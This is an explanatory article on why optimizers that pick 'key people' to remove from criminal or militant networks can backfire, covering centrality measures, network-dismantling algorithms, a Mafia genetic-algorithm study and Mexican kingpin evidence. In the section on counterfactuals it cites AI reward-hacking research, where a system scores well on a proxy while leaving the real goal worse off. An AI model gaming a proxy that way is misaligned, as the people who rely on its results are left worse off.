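# Why optimizers that target key people in social networks can backfire

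## What does it mean to target key people, and what counts as backfiring?

Targeting key people means choosing the members of a group whose loss should damage it most and removing them, usually by arrest or killing. Police forces do this to drug cartels and armies do it to militant groups. Some police forces now use software to work out from their records who is connected to whom. Some groups collapse after losing a leader, but others split into factions that fight one another, and more people die than if the leader had stayed in place. An intervention that makes things worse in this way has backfired, though determining when that has happened takes care.

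### The map and the best-placed person

A network here is a map of people and the recorded relations between them. Lebert (2025), in *Using Social Network Analysis to Combat Organized Crime*, uses the standard terms: the map is a graph, the group's members are its nodes, and links (or ties) join members who have some contact. What counts as contact depends on the records. *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms* (Darmadi, Nguyen and Wilson, 2026) uses files from an investigation of the Sicilian Mafia, which yield one map of meetings and another of phone calls. The meetings map has 95 people and 249 ties, and the phone map has 94 people and 120 ties.

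Suppose a smuggling ring has eleven members. Five unload goods at a harbour and five drive them inland. Everyone in a crew knows the rest of it, but the two crews never meet. The eleventh member, a broker, deals with two people in each crew, passes on messages and divides the money.

The broker has only four ties, while four of the crew members have five. But if the police arrest any one crew member, the ten people left can still all reach one another through a chain of contacts. If they arrest the broker, the ring splits into two sets of five with no path between them. Analysts usually measure this damage by the size of the largest connected component, which is the biggest set of nodes that can all reach one another. Arresting a crew member shrinks it from eleven to ten, while arresting the broker shrinks it to five.

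Network targeting is based on the idea that some people hold more of a network together than others, so removing the best-placed person should do the most damage per arrest. Formulas called centrality measures score how well placed each person is, but different measures can give different people the top score. According to *Jacopo Costa's quick guide to social network analysis in combating organised crime*, such analysis can help answer which nodes to target to break a network down for good. Computer scientists call the general problem network dismantling. *Generalized Network Dismantling* (2018) describes it as removing a specific set of nodes so that the network falls into isolated parts, and proposes the technique for epidemics and misinformation as well as for criminal and corruption networks. These uses differ in how the remaining nodes can respond. Unlike a computer cut off from an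 infected machine, a smuggler who loses a broker may look for another one or for a gun.

### Decapitation and the kingpin strategy

States targeted leaders long before anyone computed such scores. In *Leadership Decapitation*, a book on terrorist organisations, Jordan defines decapitation as the arrest or killing of a group's leadership.

The kingpin strategy is a policing policy based on the same idea. Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, define it as an approach in which law enforcement concentrates on capturing the leaders of criminal organisations. The name comes from the "Kingpin Strategy" that the US Drug Enforcement Administration adopted in the early 1990s. The DEA describes that original strategy as an attack on leadership, production, distribution and assets together, but most later writing uses the term only for targeting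 leaders. According to The Nation's *'Targeted Killings' Are a Drug Dealer's Best Friend*, the strategy assumes that a cartel is a hierarchy with "critical nodes" whose destruction brings down the rest, an idea with a long history in US Air Force doctrine. Giralt and Kotarska (2022), in *The Kingpin Strategy*, compare it to cutting off the head of a snake.

Decapitation selects people by rank and network analysis selects them by their position in the network, so the two methods can pick different people. The broker in the smuggling ring need not be its boss. Both methods assume that what hurts the group helps the public, but this is disputed. Supporters of the kingpin strategy, as Lindo and Padilla-Romo summarise them, expect a leader's removal to cost the organisation connections and reputation and to throw the lower ranks into disarray, so that it commits less crime. Critics also expect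 disarray, but they think subordinates will compete for the vacant place and rivals will attack while the organisation is weak.

### Optimizers and proxy objectives

An optimizer is a procedure that searches through possible options for those that score high on some objective. This definition follows *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for anything. The person who designed it is an optimizer, because they looked through possible tools for one that would hold water. In targeting, a program that tries thousands of combinations of arrests and keeps the best is an optimizer, and so is a planning team that goes down a list of suspects asking whose arrest would hurt the organisation most.

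The result then depends on the objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, observe that in most real applications the objective a designer writes down is a proxy for what they want, because broad human goals are hard to express mathematically. They argue that under strong optimization this gap can make a useful proxy harmful, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

The Mafia study shows how easily a proxy can replace the goal. Darmadi and colleagues write that effective disruption should minimise the harm that criminal networks cause, but their algorithms optimise two other measures. For a fixed number of removals, the algorithms look for the set of people whose loss most shrinks the largest connected component, while keeping down the distance between those people and the nearest police headquarters, a stand-in for cost. (The locations are random points, since the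 data contain no real ones.) The broker's arrest scores well on the first measure because it leaves the component at 5/11, or about 45 per cent, of its former size, compared with 91 per cent after the arrest of a crew member. Neither measure counts killings. Darmadi and colleagues warn that component size is a simplified metric that may mislead when a network is sparse and decentralised, but even a perfect measure of fragmentation would not show how many people get hurt.

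### Four results that pass for one another

Arguments about whether targeting "works" often run together four different results:

1. The network breaks up, meaning that its members can no longer all reach one another.
2. The organisation ends, meaning that it stops existing as a single body.
3. The organisation does less harm, for example by carrying out fewer attacks.
4. Total harm in society falls, whoever causes it.

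This confusion also appears in the scholarly debate. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, notes that optimists about targeting leaders cite cases in which a leader's death or capture led either to the group's demise or to at least some reduction in violence. Either outcome can occur without the other, since a group can survive for decades while committing little violence, or dissolve while its members fight on under new names.

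Studies also measure different things. In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price measures how long 207 terrorist groups lasted and deliberately sets aside the number and deadliness of their attacks. In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston examines campaigns against insurgents and measures whether the fighting ended, whether the government won, how many people died and how many attacks the insurgents launched. Jordan looks at both the survival of groups and their activity. Two such studies can reach opposite conclusions about decapitation without either being wrong. Political announcements add to the confusion because they tend to describe the damage to the organisation. When a US air strike killed the militant leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in Iraq in 2006, President George W. Bush said that al-Qaeda had suffered a "severe blow". That may have been true, but it didn't show whether Iraqi civilians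 would be safer in the coming year.

Even total harm has to be defined before it can be measured. Lindo and Padilla-Romo count all homicides rather than use the official count of "drug-related" ones, because they feared that the labelling was itself related to events in the drug war. Deaths are the usual measure, but other harms may not rise and fall with them. Mannes, in *Does Targeting Cartel Leaders Work?*, suggests that violence in Mexico may be falling with no sign of a major drop in drug trafficking. *Increasing intergovernmental coordination to fight crime* reports a policy that reduced violent crime but increased violence.

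While the smuggling ring's broker is free, the ring kills about two people a year, mostly over debts. When the police arrest the broker, nobody is left whom both crews trust to divide the money. The harbour crew raises its price for each load, the drivers refuse to pay, and the two sides start shooting. A gang from the next town notices and tries to take the harbour. Over the following year the goods keep arriving, but eight people die in fights between the crews, three die in the gang's attack, and one passer-by dies.

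Deaths in the town have risen from two to twelve, even though the arrest looks successful when only the ring is measured. The largest connected component has fallen from eleven to five, and the ring's own killings have dropped from two a year to none because it no longer exists.

Without a broker, both crews might instead have given up smuggling, and the two yearly deaths would have fallen to zero. The map has the same nodes, ties and score for the arrest in both versions. The versions differ in how ten people react, which the map doesn't show.

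Something close to the bad version has happened in Mexico. The Modern War Institute's *Why Mexico's Kingpin Strategy Failed* quotes a high-ranking officer who said that after one powerful organisation lost its leadership, "nobody accepted the other's leadership" and former allies turned on each other. *La raíz de la violencia* (2011) argued that the Mexican government had achieved its stated aim of "dismantling" the cartels, but that the resulting fragments carried violence into new municipalities. One officer's account and one critic's essay cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that the first result and the fourth can diverge in a real place as well as in an invented town.

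### Compared with what?

An intervention backfires when it makes the outcome that matters worse than it would otherwise have been. For example, suppose H₁ is the harm over some period after an arrest, and H₀ is the harm there would have been over the same period if the police had not made it. The effect of the arrest is H₁ − H₀, and the arrest backfired if this is positive.

Research on AI uses a similar definition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on a proxy but badly on the real goal. They count a result as bad if it is worse than the result of a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving before anyone optimizes the proxy. In one of their examples, the goal is to cut total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Under normal driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A system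 has hacked its reward if it raises average speed but leaves commuters worse off than normal driving did. In a criminal case, the base policy might be ordinary policing, a later arrest, or leaving the leader alone, and anyone claiming that an arrest backfired should specify which.

Nobody ever observes H₀, and using the period before the arrest in its place can mislead in both directions. Suppose a city had ten killings a month before an arrest and sixteen a month after it. If a gang war already under way would have brought twenty, the arrest saved four lives a month. Suppose another city went from thirty killings a month to twenty after an arrest, when a truce in the making would have brought the number down to twelve. That arrest backfired even though killings fell, because there were eight more a month than there would have been without it.

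These worries are realistic. Johnston notes that militant leaders tend to be removed at turning points in a war, when the government may already be more likely to win or to lose. In Mexico, the national homicide rate began rising in January 2008 and continued to rise for several years. That same month, the authorities captured Alfredo Beltrán Leyva, the first cartel leader removed in the government's campaign. *Cómo reducir la violencia* uses timing to link his capture to one wave of killings and the death of his brother Arturo to another. Others read the events differently. Aguilar Rivera cites a 2011 article by Poiré and Martínez whose title states that the fall of the bosses does not multiply violence. Lindo and Padilla-Romo treated the matching dates as a reason to investigate, since many other things were happening in Mexico at the time.

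Researchers therefore look for a substitute for H₀. Lindo and Padilla-Romo compare how homicides changed in municipalities where a captured leader's organisation operated with how they changed elsewhere, which works if homicides would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups. Johnston compares successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders, using 118 attempts, of which 46 succeeded. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. For example, Russian agents allegedly put a bomb in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but he survived because a change of itinerary put him in another vehicle. Johnston acknowledges that this comparison measures only the difference between success and failure, and that a failed attempt may have effects of its own.

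Whether targeting someone appears to backfire can also depend on how long the effects are measured. After Mexican special forces killed the cartel leader known as El Mencho in February 2026, retaliation spread across the country and died down within days, according to Good Authority's *Taking out cartel leaders doesn't reduce drug flows or violence* (2026). Regional commanders could still fight over the succession months later, so a count of violence that stops after a week or a month may show a decrease when the overall effect is an increase, or the reverse.

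### The wrong person and the wrong forecast

Targeting can also fail more simply through misidentification, which means picking the wrong person. West Midlands PCC's *Social Network Analysis Primer* (2021), written for a British police ethics committee, explains how a network map can lead to this mistake. If suspect A is tied to B, and B is tied to C, then C appears near A on the map, but the police would need further evidence to conclude that A and C have anything to do with each other. Gaps in the data cause errors too. Darmadi and colleagues note that their Mafia records lean towards people the investigators already knew about, so a person who looks central may only be well documented.

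Misidentification can get the wrong person arrested or killed, and better records and stricter standards of proof can reduce it. They would not have helped the town with the smuggling ring, because the police there had the right person and every tie on their map was correct. Their error was misjudging how the ring would respond. Most disputes over the kingpin strategy and decapitation concern this kind of error. For example, analysts agreed that Osama bin Laden led al-Qaeda but disagreed about what it would do without him.

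## How do algorithms decide who is key?

A program that looks for key people starts from a map of ties and returns a ranking or a list of people to remove. The result depends on what the program counts.

A network of nine people is small enough to check this by hand. A1, A2, A3 and A4 all know one another, and so do B1, B2, B3 and B4. A broker, X, knows only A1 and B1.

### Counting ties and counting paths

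Centrality began as a way of studying conversation. Alex Bavelas introduced the idea in 1948, and researchers at MIT then ran experiments in which small groups solved problems while only certain members could communicate. Rival formulas multiplied over the next three decades. Linton Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, sorted them into a few families and gave degree and betweenness the form that analysts still use. (This is a different Freeman from the one who wrote on terrorist leaders.)

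Degree is a count of ties:

degree(k) = Σ a(i, k)

Here a(i, k) is 1 if persons i and k share a tie and 0 if they don't, and the sum runs over everyone else in the network. A1 has ties to three colleagues and X, for a degree of 4. X has degree 2, the lowest of the nine people. Freeman interprets degree as a person's potential for communication, since someone with many ties is "in the thick of things".

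Betweenness counts shortest paths:

betweenness(k) = Σ gᵢⱼ(k) / gᵢⱼ

For each pair of other people i and j, gᵢⱼ is the number of shortest paths between them, and gᵢⱼ(k) is the number of those that pass through k. If two people have two equally short routes and k is on one of them, k gets half a point. Any message from an A to a B must pass through X, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, so X scores 16. A1 stands between three colleagues and the five people outside their group (X and the four Bs), so A1 scores 3 × 5 = 15. B1 also scores 15, and the other six people score 0.

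So A1 and B1 rank first on degree, and X ranks first on betweenness by a single point. Freeman interprets betweenness as potential for control, because a go-between can withhold or distort a message. i2 Group's *Betweenness*, a help page for its commercial investigation software, similarly explains that the measure can identify "gatekeeper" entities that may control the flow of information between parts of a network.

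That reading holds only if messages take the shortest route and two people with several equally short routes between them are equally likely to use any of them. *A measure of betweenness centrality* gives a case where it fails. Two large groups are linked by a direct tie between one member of each, and a third person knows both of those members. No shortest path runs through the third person, so their score is low, even though plenty of news may travel through them. The score also weights every pair equally, so A3 and B4, who may never deal with each other, add as much to X's score as two bosses would.

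*Centrality and network flow* (2005) generalises this criticism. Things move through networks in different ways. A parcel is in one place at a time, while a person who passes on gossip still has it. The paper's simulations show that standard centrality formulas give the "wrong" answer for kinds of flow they were not built for, and it concludes that the most common formulas do not suit most of the flows researchers care about. A drug ring moves goods, money, orders and rumours through some of the same ties, and there is no reason to expect one formula to fit them all.

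### Choosing a set instead of a person

Degree and betweenness describe people's positions in the intact network. In Borgatti's key-player problem, published in 2006, the choice of key people depends instead on the analyst's purpose. In one version, the analyst needs starting points for spreading something, such as information. In the other, the analyst looks for the set of people whose removal would fragment the network most. Borgatti found that the standard centrality measures were not optimal for either purpose.

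Part of the reason is that the score applies to the set as a whole. With one removal allowed, X is the best choice. Removing X leaves two groups of four, so the largest connected component falls from nine people to four, while removing A1 leaves groups of five and three. With two removals, a ranking by betweenness suggests X and then A1 (or B1, which ties with A1). Removing X and A1 leaves A2, A3 and A4 in one group and all four Bs in the other. Removing A1 and B1 does more damage, because it leaves two groups of three and X alone. Seven people remain in either case, making 21 pairs. Nine of those pairs can still reach each other after X and A1 are removed, but only six can after A1 and B1 are removed. X isn't in the best pair because it has nobody left to connect once A1 and B1 are gone.

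The behavioural assumption here is that the people who remain keep exactly the ties they had and make no new ones, even though A2 and B2 would have an obvious reason to look for each other.

### A key player whose associates react

Economists have a version of the problem in which the others do respond. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, model a group whose members each choose how much effort to put into some activity, which may be crime. Leaving out a term for competition across the whole group, member i's payoff is

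αxᵢ − ½βxᵢ² + λxᵢ Σ gᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is i's own effort and gᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j share a tie and 0 otherwise. The first term is what effort earns on its own. The second makes each extra unit worth less than the last. The third is where the network comes in: the harder i's contacts work, the more i gains from working too, as when a burglar does better with an active fence.

Each member picks the effort that pays best given what the others are doing. Write a for λ/β, the strength of this mutual encouragement, and choose units so that α/β equals 1. The best choice is then

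xᵢ = 1 + a × (the total effort of i's contacts)

Since the contacts' efforts also depend on i's, the equations have to be solved together. The solution is a centrality measure named after the sociologist Phillip Bonacich. It counts every route that starts at a person and gives a route of length k the weight aᵏ. If a is too large, mutual encouragement raises efforts without limit and the equations have no solution.

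The key player is the member whose removal most lowers total effort after everyone left has adjusted. Ballester and colleagues prove that nobody has to re-solve the equations for each candidate, because the fall in total effort, in these units, is

cᵢ = bᵢ² / mᵢᵢ

where bᵢ is i's Bonacich centrality and mᵢᵢ is the part of it that comes from routes leading back to i. They call this score intercentrality.

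Total effort in the network of nine is 13.1 when a = 0.1. The table lists the earlier measures and the result of removing each kind of person.

| Person removed | Degree | Betweenness | Largest component afterwards | Total effort afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 16 | 4 | 11.4 |
| A1 or B1 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 10.8 |
| Any of the other six | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11.1 |

Removing X breaks up the network the most but reduces activity the least. Even removing A2, whose betweenness is zero, reduces activity more. X has few ties and so encourages few people, and arresting X leaves two close groups of four who go on encouraging one another. X, the broker, becomes the key player only when a is just below about 0.315, the limit beyond which there is no solution for this network.

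Ballester and colleagues work through an example with the same shape as the smuggling ring in the previous section: two groups of five and a broker who knows two people in each. When a is 0.1, the key player is one of the four people who deal with the broker, with an intercentrality of 3.28 against the broker's 2.92. When a is 0.2, the key player is the broker, with 41.67 against 40.33. The network is the same in both cases. Only a differs, and it measures how strongly one member's effort encourages another's, which no record of meetings or phone calls shows directly. As in Borgatti's problem, the best set to remove isn't simply the top-ranked individuals. At a = 0.2, the best pair is one of the broker's contacts from each group, even though the broker ranks first individually.

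This improves on counting paths because the people who remain can respond to the removal, but only by changing how hard they work alongside the contacts they still have. Losing a contact always makes effort less worthwhile, so every removal lowers total effort, whoever the target is, and an arrest cannot backfire in this model whatever values its parameters take. The model has no vacant job for anyone to fight over, and an hour spent unloading a boat counts the same as an hour spent shooting at a rival. Ballester and colleagues sketch an extension in which members may leave the network, but they do not consider one in which members replace the person who has gone.

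### From hubs to learned methods

Computer scientists and physicists extended the fragmentation problem to networks of millions of nodes. They usually start from a 2000 paper in which Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási found that networks with a few very well-connected hubs, such as the internet, survive the random loss of many nodes but break apart quickly when someone removes the hubs.

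*NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves a largest connected component of at most θN nodes, where N is the number of nodes in the original network and θ is a given threshold. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee the best answer for every large network in a practical amount of time, and all the methods in use are approximations.

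Early approximations removed nodes in order of centrality, sometimes recalculating the scores after each removal. A second generation tried to take account of how removals work together. One well-known example is collective influence, which Flaviano Morone and Hernán Makse proposed in 2015:

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1)

Here k is a node's degree and the sum runs over the nodes exactly ℓ steps from i. A node scores highly if it has many ties and also stands within reach of other well-connected nodes. The analyst chooses ℓ, and the choice matters. In the network of nine, A1 beats X by 21 to 6 when ℓ is 1, and X beats A1 by 12 to 9 when ℓ is 2. (The method was meant for much larger and sparser networks than this one.)

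*The web of federal crimes in Brazil* (da Cunha and Gonçalves, 2018) tested ways of breaking up a criminal network, using anonymised Brazilian Federal Police records of 23,666 people in investigations of every kind of federal crime. The largest connected component held 9,887 of them. In simulations, removing people at random broke it up completely only after 80 per cent had gone. A method that first finds tightly knit communities and then removes the people who link them detached the communities from the core after removing about 2 per cent. Collective influence did worse on this network than both that method and betweenness recalculated after each removal.

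Unusually, da Cunha and Gonçalves explain why breaking up a criminal network should reduce crime. They cite a theory that belonging to a criminal group strengthens a person's impulse to offend, and conclude that "atomizing" the group would in theory lower crime rates. Their simulations cannot test this because they track the size of the component, not crime. They also argue that an arrested person keeps some place in the network and that only rehabilitation or death removes a node entirely. They therefore recommend education and work over prison. They acknowledge that killing key people would have similar effects on the network, but call it reprehensible.

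Researchers began applying machine learning to this problem around 2020. FINDER, by Changjun Fan and colleagues, uses deep reinforcement learning. A neural network learns by trial and error which node to remove next, then applies this to networks it was not trained on. GDM learns from small networks for which the best answer is already known. The system in *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) learns which features of a node matter, whereas earlier systems relied on features that people had designed. The paper lists arresting key members of criminal organisations among the uses of such methods. Its opening illustration shows a social network that breaks into small pieces after losing 7 per cent of its nodes.

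Learned methods have not displaced the older ones. In November 2026 Yang and colleagues compared 30 methods, 12 of them learned, on 185 networks that ranged from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. The task was to remove nodes until the largest connected component was down to a tenth of the network. Random removal needed a median of 77 per cent of the nodes, recalculated degree 16 per cent, and FINDER, the only learned method to finish on every network, 15 per cent. CoreHD, a simple rule from 2016, needed 11 per cent and typically took less than two seconds. It repeatedly strips away the network's dead ends and removes the best-connected node that is left. But CoreHD ranked poorly on a measure of how many pairs of nodes stayed connected during the removals, so people who agree that fragmentation is the goal can still disagree about which method is best.

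Some researchers ask language models directly which people are key. In *Bridging Visualization and Optimization* (2025), a model that can read images is told that it is an expert in network science, given a drawing of the network, and asked to choose nodes to remove. *Structure-Aware Cooperative Ensemble Evolutionary Optimization on Combinatorial Problems* (2025) prints a similar prompt, which asks for the node most likely to collapse the network, defined as making "the largest connected component as small as possible". *Visual Evolutionary Optimization on Graph-Structured Combinatorial Problems with MLLMs* (2025) combines the model with an evolutionary search, in which the model proposes changes to candidate sets and a program scores them by how much the largest component shrinks. This combination beat an ordinary evolutionary search on a map of friendships in a karate club, but that standard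 test case has only 34 members, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks.

Other researchers have language models write the algorithm. One such system, LLM4CN, did badly in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. It finished on only 55 per cent of the networks, took a median of 78 minutes when it did, and needed to remove about 20 per cent of the nodes. A more ambitious system, described by Alagharu, Pu and colleagues in *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (October 2026), pairs a coding agent with a learned simulator. The agent writes a program that picks interventions, the simulator predicts what follows, and the agent receives a score and an estimate of how much each action contributed. It can also use the simulator to test what would have happened if the program had picked different interventions. The resulting programs matched or beat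 the best existing method in 138 of 141 settings.

Unlike the others, this system judges an action by later events instead of by the shape of the network immediately afterwards. It simulates only kinds of diffusion, such as an infection passing along ties or a rumour spreading. Vaccinating one person may protect that person's contacts, but it gives none of them a motive to attack anyone, as an arrest might. A simulator for arrests would have to include motives, and its designers would no longer know the general form of the process in advance.

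### The Sicilian Mafia study

The 2026 genetic-algorithm study by Darmadi and colleagues comes closer than most of this work to the decisions of a real police force. Its data come from *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks through Data Analysis* (2020), in which Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues drew two maps from a detention order that a judge in Messina issued in March 2007. The order came near the end of the Montagna Operation, an anti-Mafia investigation into two clans that had worked their way into public building contracts. The first map shows meetings observed in police stakeouts and has 101 people and 256 ties. The second shows wiretapped phone calls and has 100 people and 124 ties. Darmadi and colleagues used slightly smaller versions of both. Some people on the maps belonged to neither clan, and someone such as a baker could appear simply for knowing a member.

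Cavallaro and colleagues removed people in order of four centrality scores and tracked ρ, the size of the largest component as a share of its original size. Betweenness worked best, and removing about 5 per cent of the people by this score cut connectivity by 70 per cent. Katz centrality, which is almost the same as the Bonacich measure in the model of Ballester and colleagues, worked worst. Cavallaro and colleagues advise police to favour measures based on paths. But ρ falls when paths break, and betweenness counts paths, so the test favoured betweenness. A police force that wanted to reduce total activity, and believed the Ballester model, could have good reason to prefer Katz centrality.

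Darmadi and colleagues add a cost to this. One of their two algorithms gives every possible set of arrests a single score:

score = ½(1 − ρ) + ½(1 − D)

D is the average distance from the people in the set to their nearest police headquarters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying every set is impractical because there are about 58 million ways to choose five people from the 95 on the meetings map. A genetic algorithm searches by imitating breeding. It starts with 500 random sets of a fixed size, scores them, combines parts of the better ones into new sets, makes some random changes, and repeats the process for 500 generations. Darmadi and colleagues ran each of their two algorithms 90 times, once for each number of arrests from one to 90. The second algorithm scores ρ and D separately and looks for sets that no other set beats on both.

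For the network of nine, ρ is 4/9 after the arrest of X and 5/9 after the arrest of A1. X gets the higher score if both live equally far from a headquarters, but A1 does if X lives more than 0.11 further away on the scale. Because the study's locations are random, the experiment can show that the algorithm trades fragmentation against distance as intended, but not that the sets it picked would have been easy to arrest in Sicily.

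Darmadi and colleagues also compared their choices with the real arrests, using 41 removals in each case and averaging over the two maps. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Who chose the 41 people | ρ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The police | 0.093 | 76.7 |
| Genetic algorithm with a single score | 0.053 | 57.3 |
| Genetic algorithm with separate goals | 0.052 | 74.3 |
| Ranking by betweenness | 0.041 | 81.5 |

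Plain betweenness fragmented the network most and also did better than the genetic algorithms when there were few arrests. The genetic algorithms saved distance. Darmadi and colleagues conclude that their methods outperform the real arrests, which is true on these two measures. But the police were not trying to minimise ρ, and after 41 people are removed from a network of about 95, very little of it remains connected under any method.

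Darmadi and colleagues caution that ρ may mislead when a network is loosely connected to begin with. Imagine a group made up of ten separate cells of nine people each. If the police arrest everyone in one cell, the largest component still has nine members, so ρ stays at 1 even though the group has lost a tenth of its members. Darmadi and colleagues consider the measure adequate for the Montagna maps, which are dense. They also note that their network stays fixed, while real ones reorganise.

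A larger problem than either caveat is that the score has no term for violence. X's arrest gets the same score whether the As and the Bs then go to war or give up crime. More generations or a better search would find sets with higher scores, but each set's score would still be the same for both outcomes.

Darmadi and colleagues built their framework so that others could add objectives, so the missing term could become a third objective that subtracts the number of deaths expected after each set of arrests. The algorithm would then need an estimate of that number for every set it considers. A map of meetings or phone calls doesn't provide one, so the estimate would have to come from what happened to violence after real leaders were removed.

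## Did removing cartel leaders raise violence in Mexico?

In December 2006, in his second week as president of Mexico, Felipe Calderón sent 6,500 federal troops to his home state of Michoacán to fight drug cartels. By 2011, about 45,000 troops were involved across the country. Earlier presidents had also used the army, but *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) argues that this campaign differed in its scale and in its pursuit of leaders. The government seized 20 per cent less cocaine than the previous administration and destroyed 38 per cent less marijuana and opium poppy. But in March 2009 it published a list of the 37 most wanted drug lords, and by January 2011 its forces had captured or killed 20 of them.

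Before the campaign, Mexico's monthly homicide rate was steady at about 0.8 per 100,000 people. It dipped when the campaign began, started to climb a year later, and by the end of 2010 was 150 per cent above its pre-campaign level.

Mexico became the main test of the kingpin strategy because most countries have few cartel leaders to remove, while Mexico removed dozens within a few years, on different dates and in different places. Its death certificates also give the month of each homicide and the municipality, one of about 2,450 units of local government. Researchers could therefore check whether killings rose in particular places after particular removals, as well as in the country as a whole.

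### Why the timing proves little

The main objection is that governments go after leaders in places that are already getting more violent. Alejandro Poiré, who served as the president's security spokesman, and Martínez argued in 2011 that turf wars between cartels drove the killings and also drew the government in. Calderón and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion but accept that this could happen. They add that intelligence agencies may find it easier to penetrate a cartel with internal splits, in which case the splits would cause both the arrest and the killings that follow it.

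Soldiers often arrived in an area before the authorities arrested anyone there, so a rise in killings after an arrest might instead be a response to the soldiers.

Violence also spreads from one town to another. Suppose an arrest causes killings to rise from 10 to 15 a month in one town and, as the fighting spreads, from 10 to 13 in the next. A researcher who uses the second town as the comparison would conclude that the arrest added two killings a month, when it added five in the first town and three in the second, for a total of eight.

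The government's list of drug-related homicides may be biased, as Lindo and Padilla-Romo feared. It also began only in December 2006, so it doesn't cover the years before the campaign.

### Leaders and lieutenants

Calderón and colleagues studied the capture or killing of 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants from seven cartels between December 2006 and December 2010. Leaders ran whole cartels, while lieutenants ran the business in a particular area. These removals took place in 73 municipalities.

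As a substitute for the official list, the researchers looked in the death certificates for a group of victims whose numbers rose and fell with those on the list. They tried more than a million combinations of age and sex, and men aged 15 to 39 fitted best. They used homicides in this group as a proxy for killings between cartels, and all other homicides as a proxy for violence against the general population. The division is rough because it counts a murdered 20-year-old student as a cartel death but not a murdered 45-year-old trafficker.

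The comparison used synthetic controls, which are weighted averages of places where no leader was removed. Suppose a town had 10 killings a month before a cartel leader was arrested there, while two other towns had 6 and 16. Giving the town with 6 a weight of 60 per cent and the town with 16 a weight of 40 per cent produces an average of 10. If killings in those two towns then rise to 7 and 17, the weighted average rises to 11, which is the estimate of what would have happened in the first town without the arrest. If killings there actually rise to 15, the estimated effect of the arrest is four extra killings a month, or 36 per cent more than without it.

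The real mixtures matched each municipality's homicides in each of the six months before a removal and in each of the five years before that. Most combined about ten places. To limit the problem of violence crossing boundaries, the researchers left out any place that bordered a municipality with a removal.

The table shows the estimated percentage change in homicides compared with the synthetic controls. An asterisk marks results that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if removals had no effect.

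| Place and victims | Leader, months 1–6 | Leader, months 7–12 | Lieutenant, months 1–6 | Lieutenant, months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same municipality, men aged 15–39 | +36* | +19 | +9 | −8 |
| Same municipality, everyone else | +34* | +34 | +2 | −4 |
| Bordering municipalities, men aged 15–39 | −2 | −4 | +6 | +4 |
| Bordering municipalities, everyone else | +12 | +30* | +7 | +12 |

Killings rose by about a third in municipalities where a cartel leader was removed, and they also rose among people outside the age group most involved in the drug trade. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the same municipality. Calderón and colleagues conclude that the local effect of removing a leader is concentrated in the first six months, but there is little evidence that it ends then. Leaders were removed in only 13 of the municipalities, so the estimates are imprecise. For the general population,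 the estimated effect is as large in the second six months as in the first, and it is not statistically significant only because it is less precise.

The change in killings in bordering municipalities differed between well-connected places and the rest. The researchers counted a municipality as "strategic" if it had an airport, a landing strip, a seaport, a freight rail crossing or a crossing into the United States. Their model implies that in the six months after a leader's removal, drug-related killings rose by about 86 per cent in strategic neighbours and fell by about 30 per cent in other neighbours, though the fall could be due to chance. The researchers report a 165 per cent rise in strategic neighbours, but that figure is the gap between the two groups. The finding also depends on using the government's list of drug-related deaths, because the gap in death certificates is smaller and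 could be due to chance.

Lieutenants mattered more near these routes. After a lieutenant's removal, the gap between strategic and other neighbours was 52 per cent on the government's list. For homicides in the general population, the gap was 33 per cent in the second six months.

None of these results covers Ciudad Juárez, the border city that accounted for a fifth of all drug-related homicides in the period. Calderón and colleagues left it out because no combination of other places could match its level of violence. Including Juárez produced very large estimates that were due to that city alone.

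The matching also only partly accounts for troop deployments. It compares places with similar past homicides, but the researchers had no municipal data on where soldiers went, so they could not separate the effects of a removal from those of a deployment just before it.

### Following the cartel's territory

Lindo and Padilla-Romo used a different comparison. A cartel that loses a leader in one city may become unstable everywhere it operates, so they needed to know where each cartel was present. They used a map that other researchers had built by searching online news and blogs for places where cartels and municipalities were mentioned together. They used only data from the years before the campaign, so that the captures could not have affected the map. The map showed at least one of the five cartels or alliances then active in 230 municipalities and none in the other 2,224.

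They then looked only at the first capture from each cartel after the campaign began. One capture can lead to another, so counting each separately would mix the effect of the first with the effects of those it led to. The five captures took place between August 2007 and December 2008. Three of the five men were regional lieutenants, though newspapers usually describe the results as the effect of capturing a leader.

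The researchers compared places connected to a cartel that had already lost someone with places connected to no cartel or to one that had not yet lost anyone. The data cover January 2001 to December 2010. The table shows the percentage changes that their preferred estimates imply, with asterisks as before.

| Place | Months 0–5 | Months 6–11 | A year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipality of the capture | +80* | +64* | +79* |
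| Bordering municipality where the cartel operated | +29 | +17 | −4 |
| More distant municipality where the cartel operated | +7* | +9 | +18* |
| Bordering municipality without the cartel | −5 | −10* | −7 |

Homicides in the affected places were not rising unusually in the year before a capture, which is evidence against the objection that captures merely followed violence. The increase in homicides after captures was mainly among working-age men. Arrests for domestic violence did not rise, as they might have if these places had become more violent in general.

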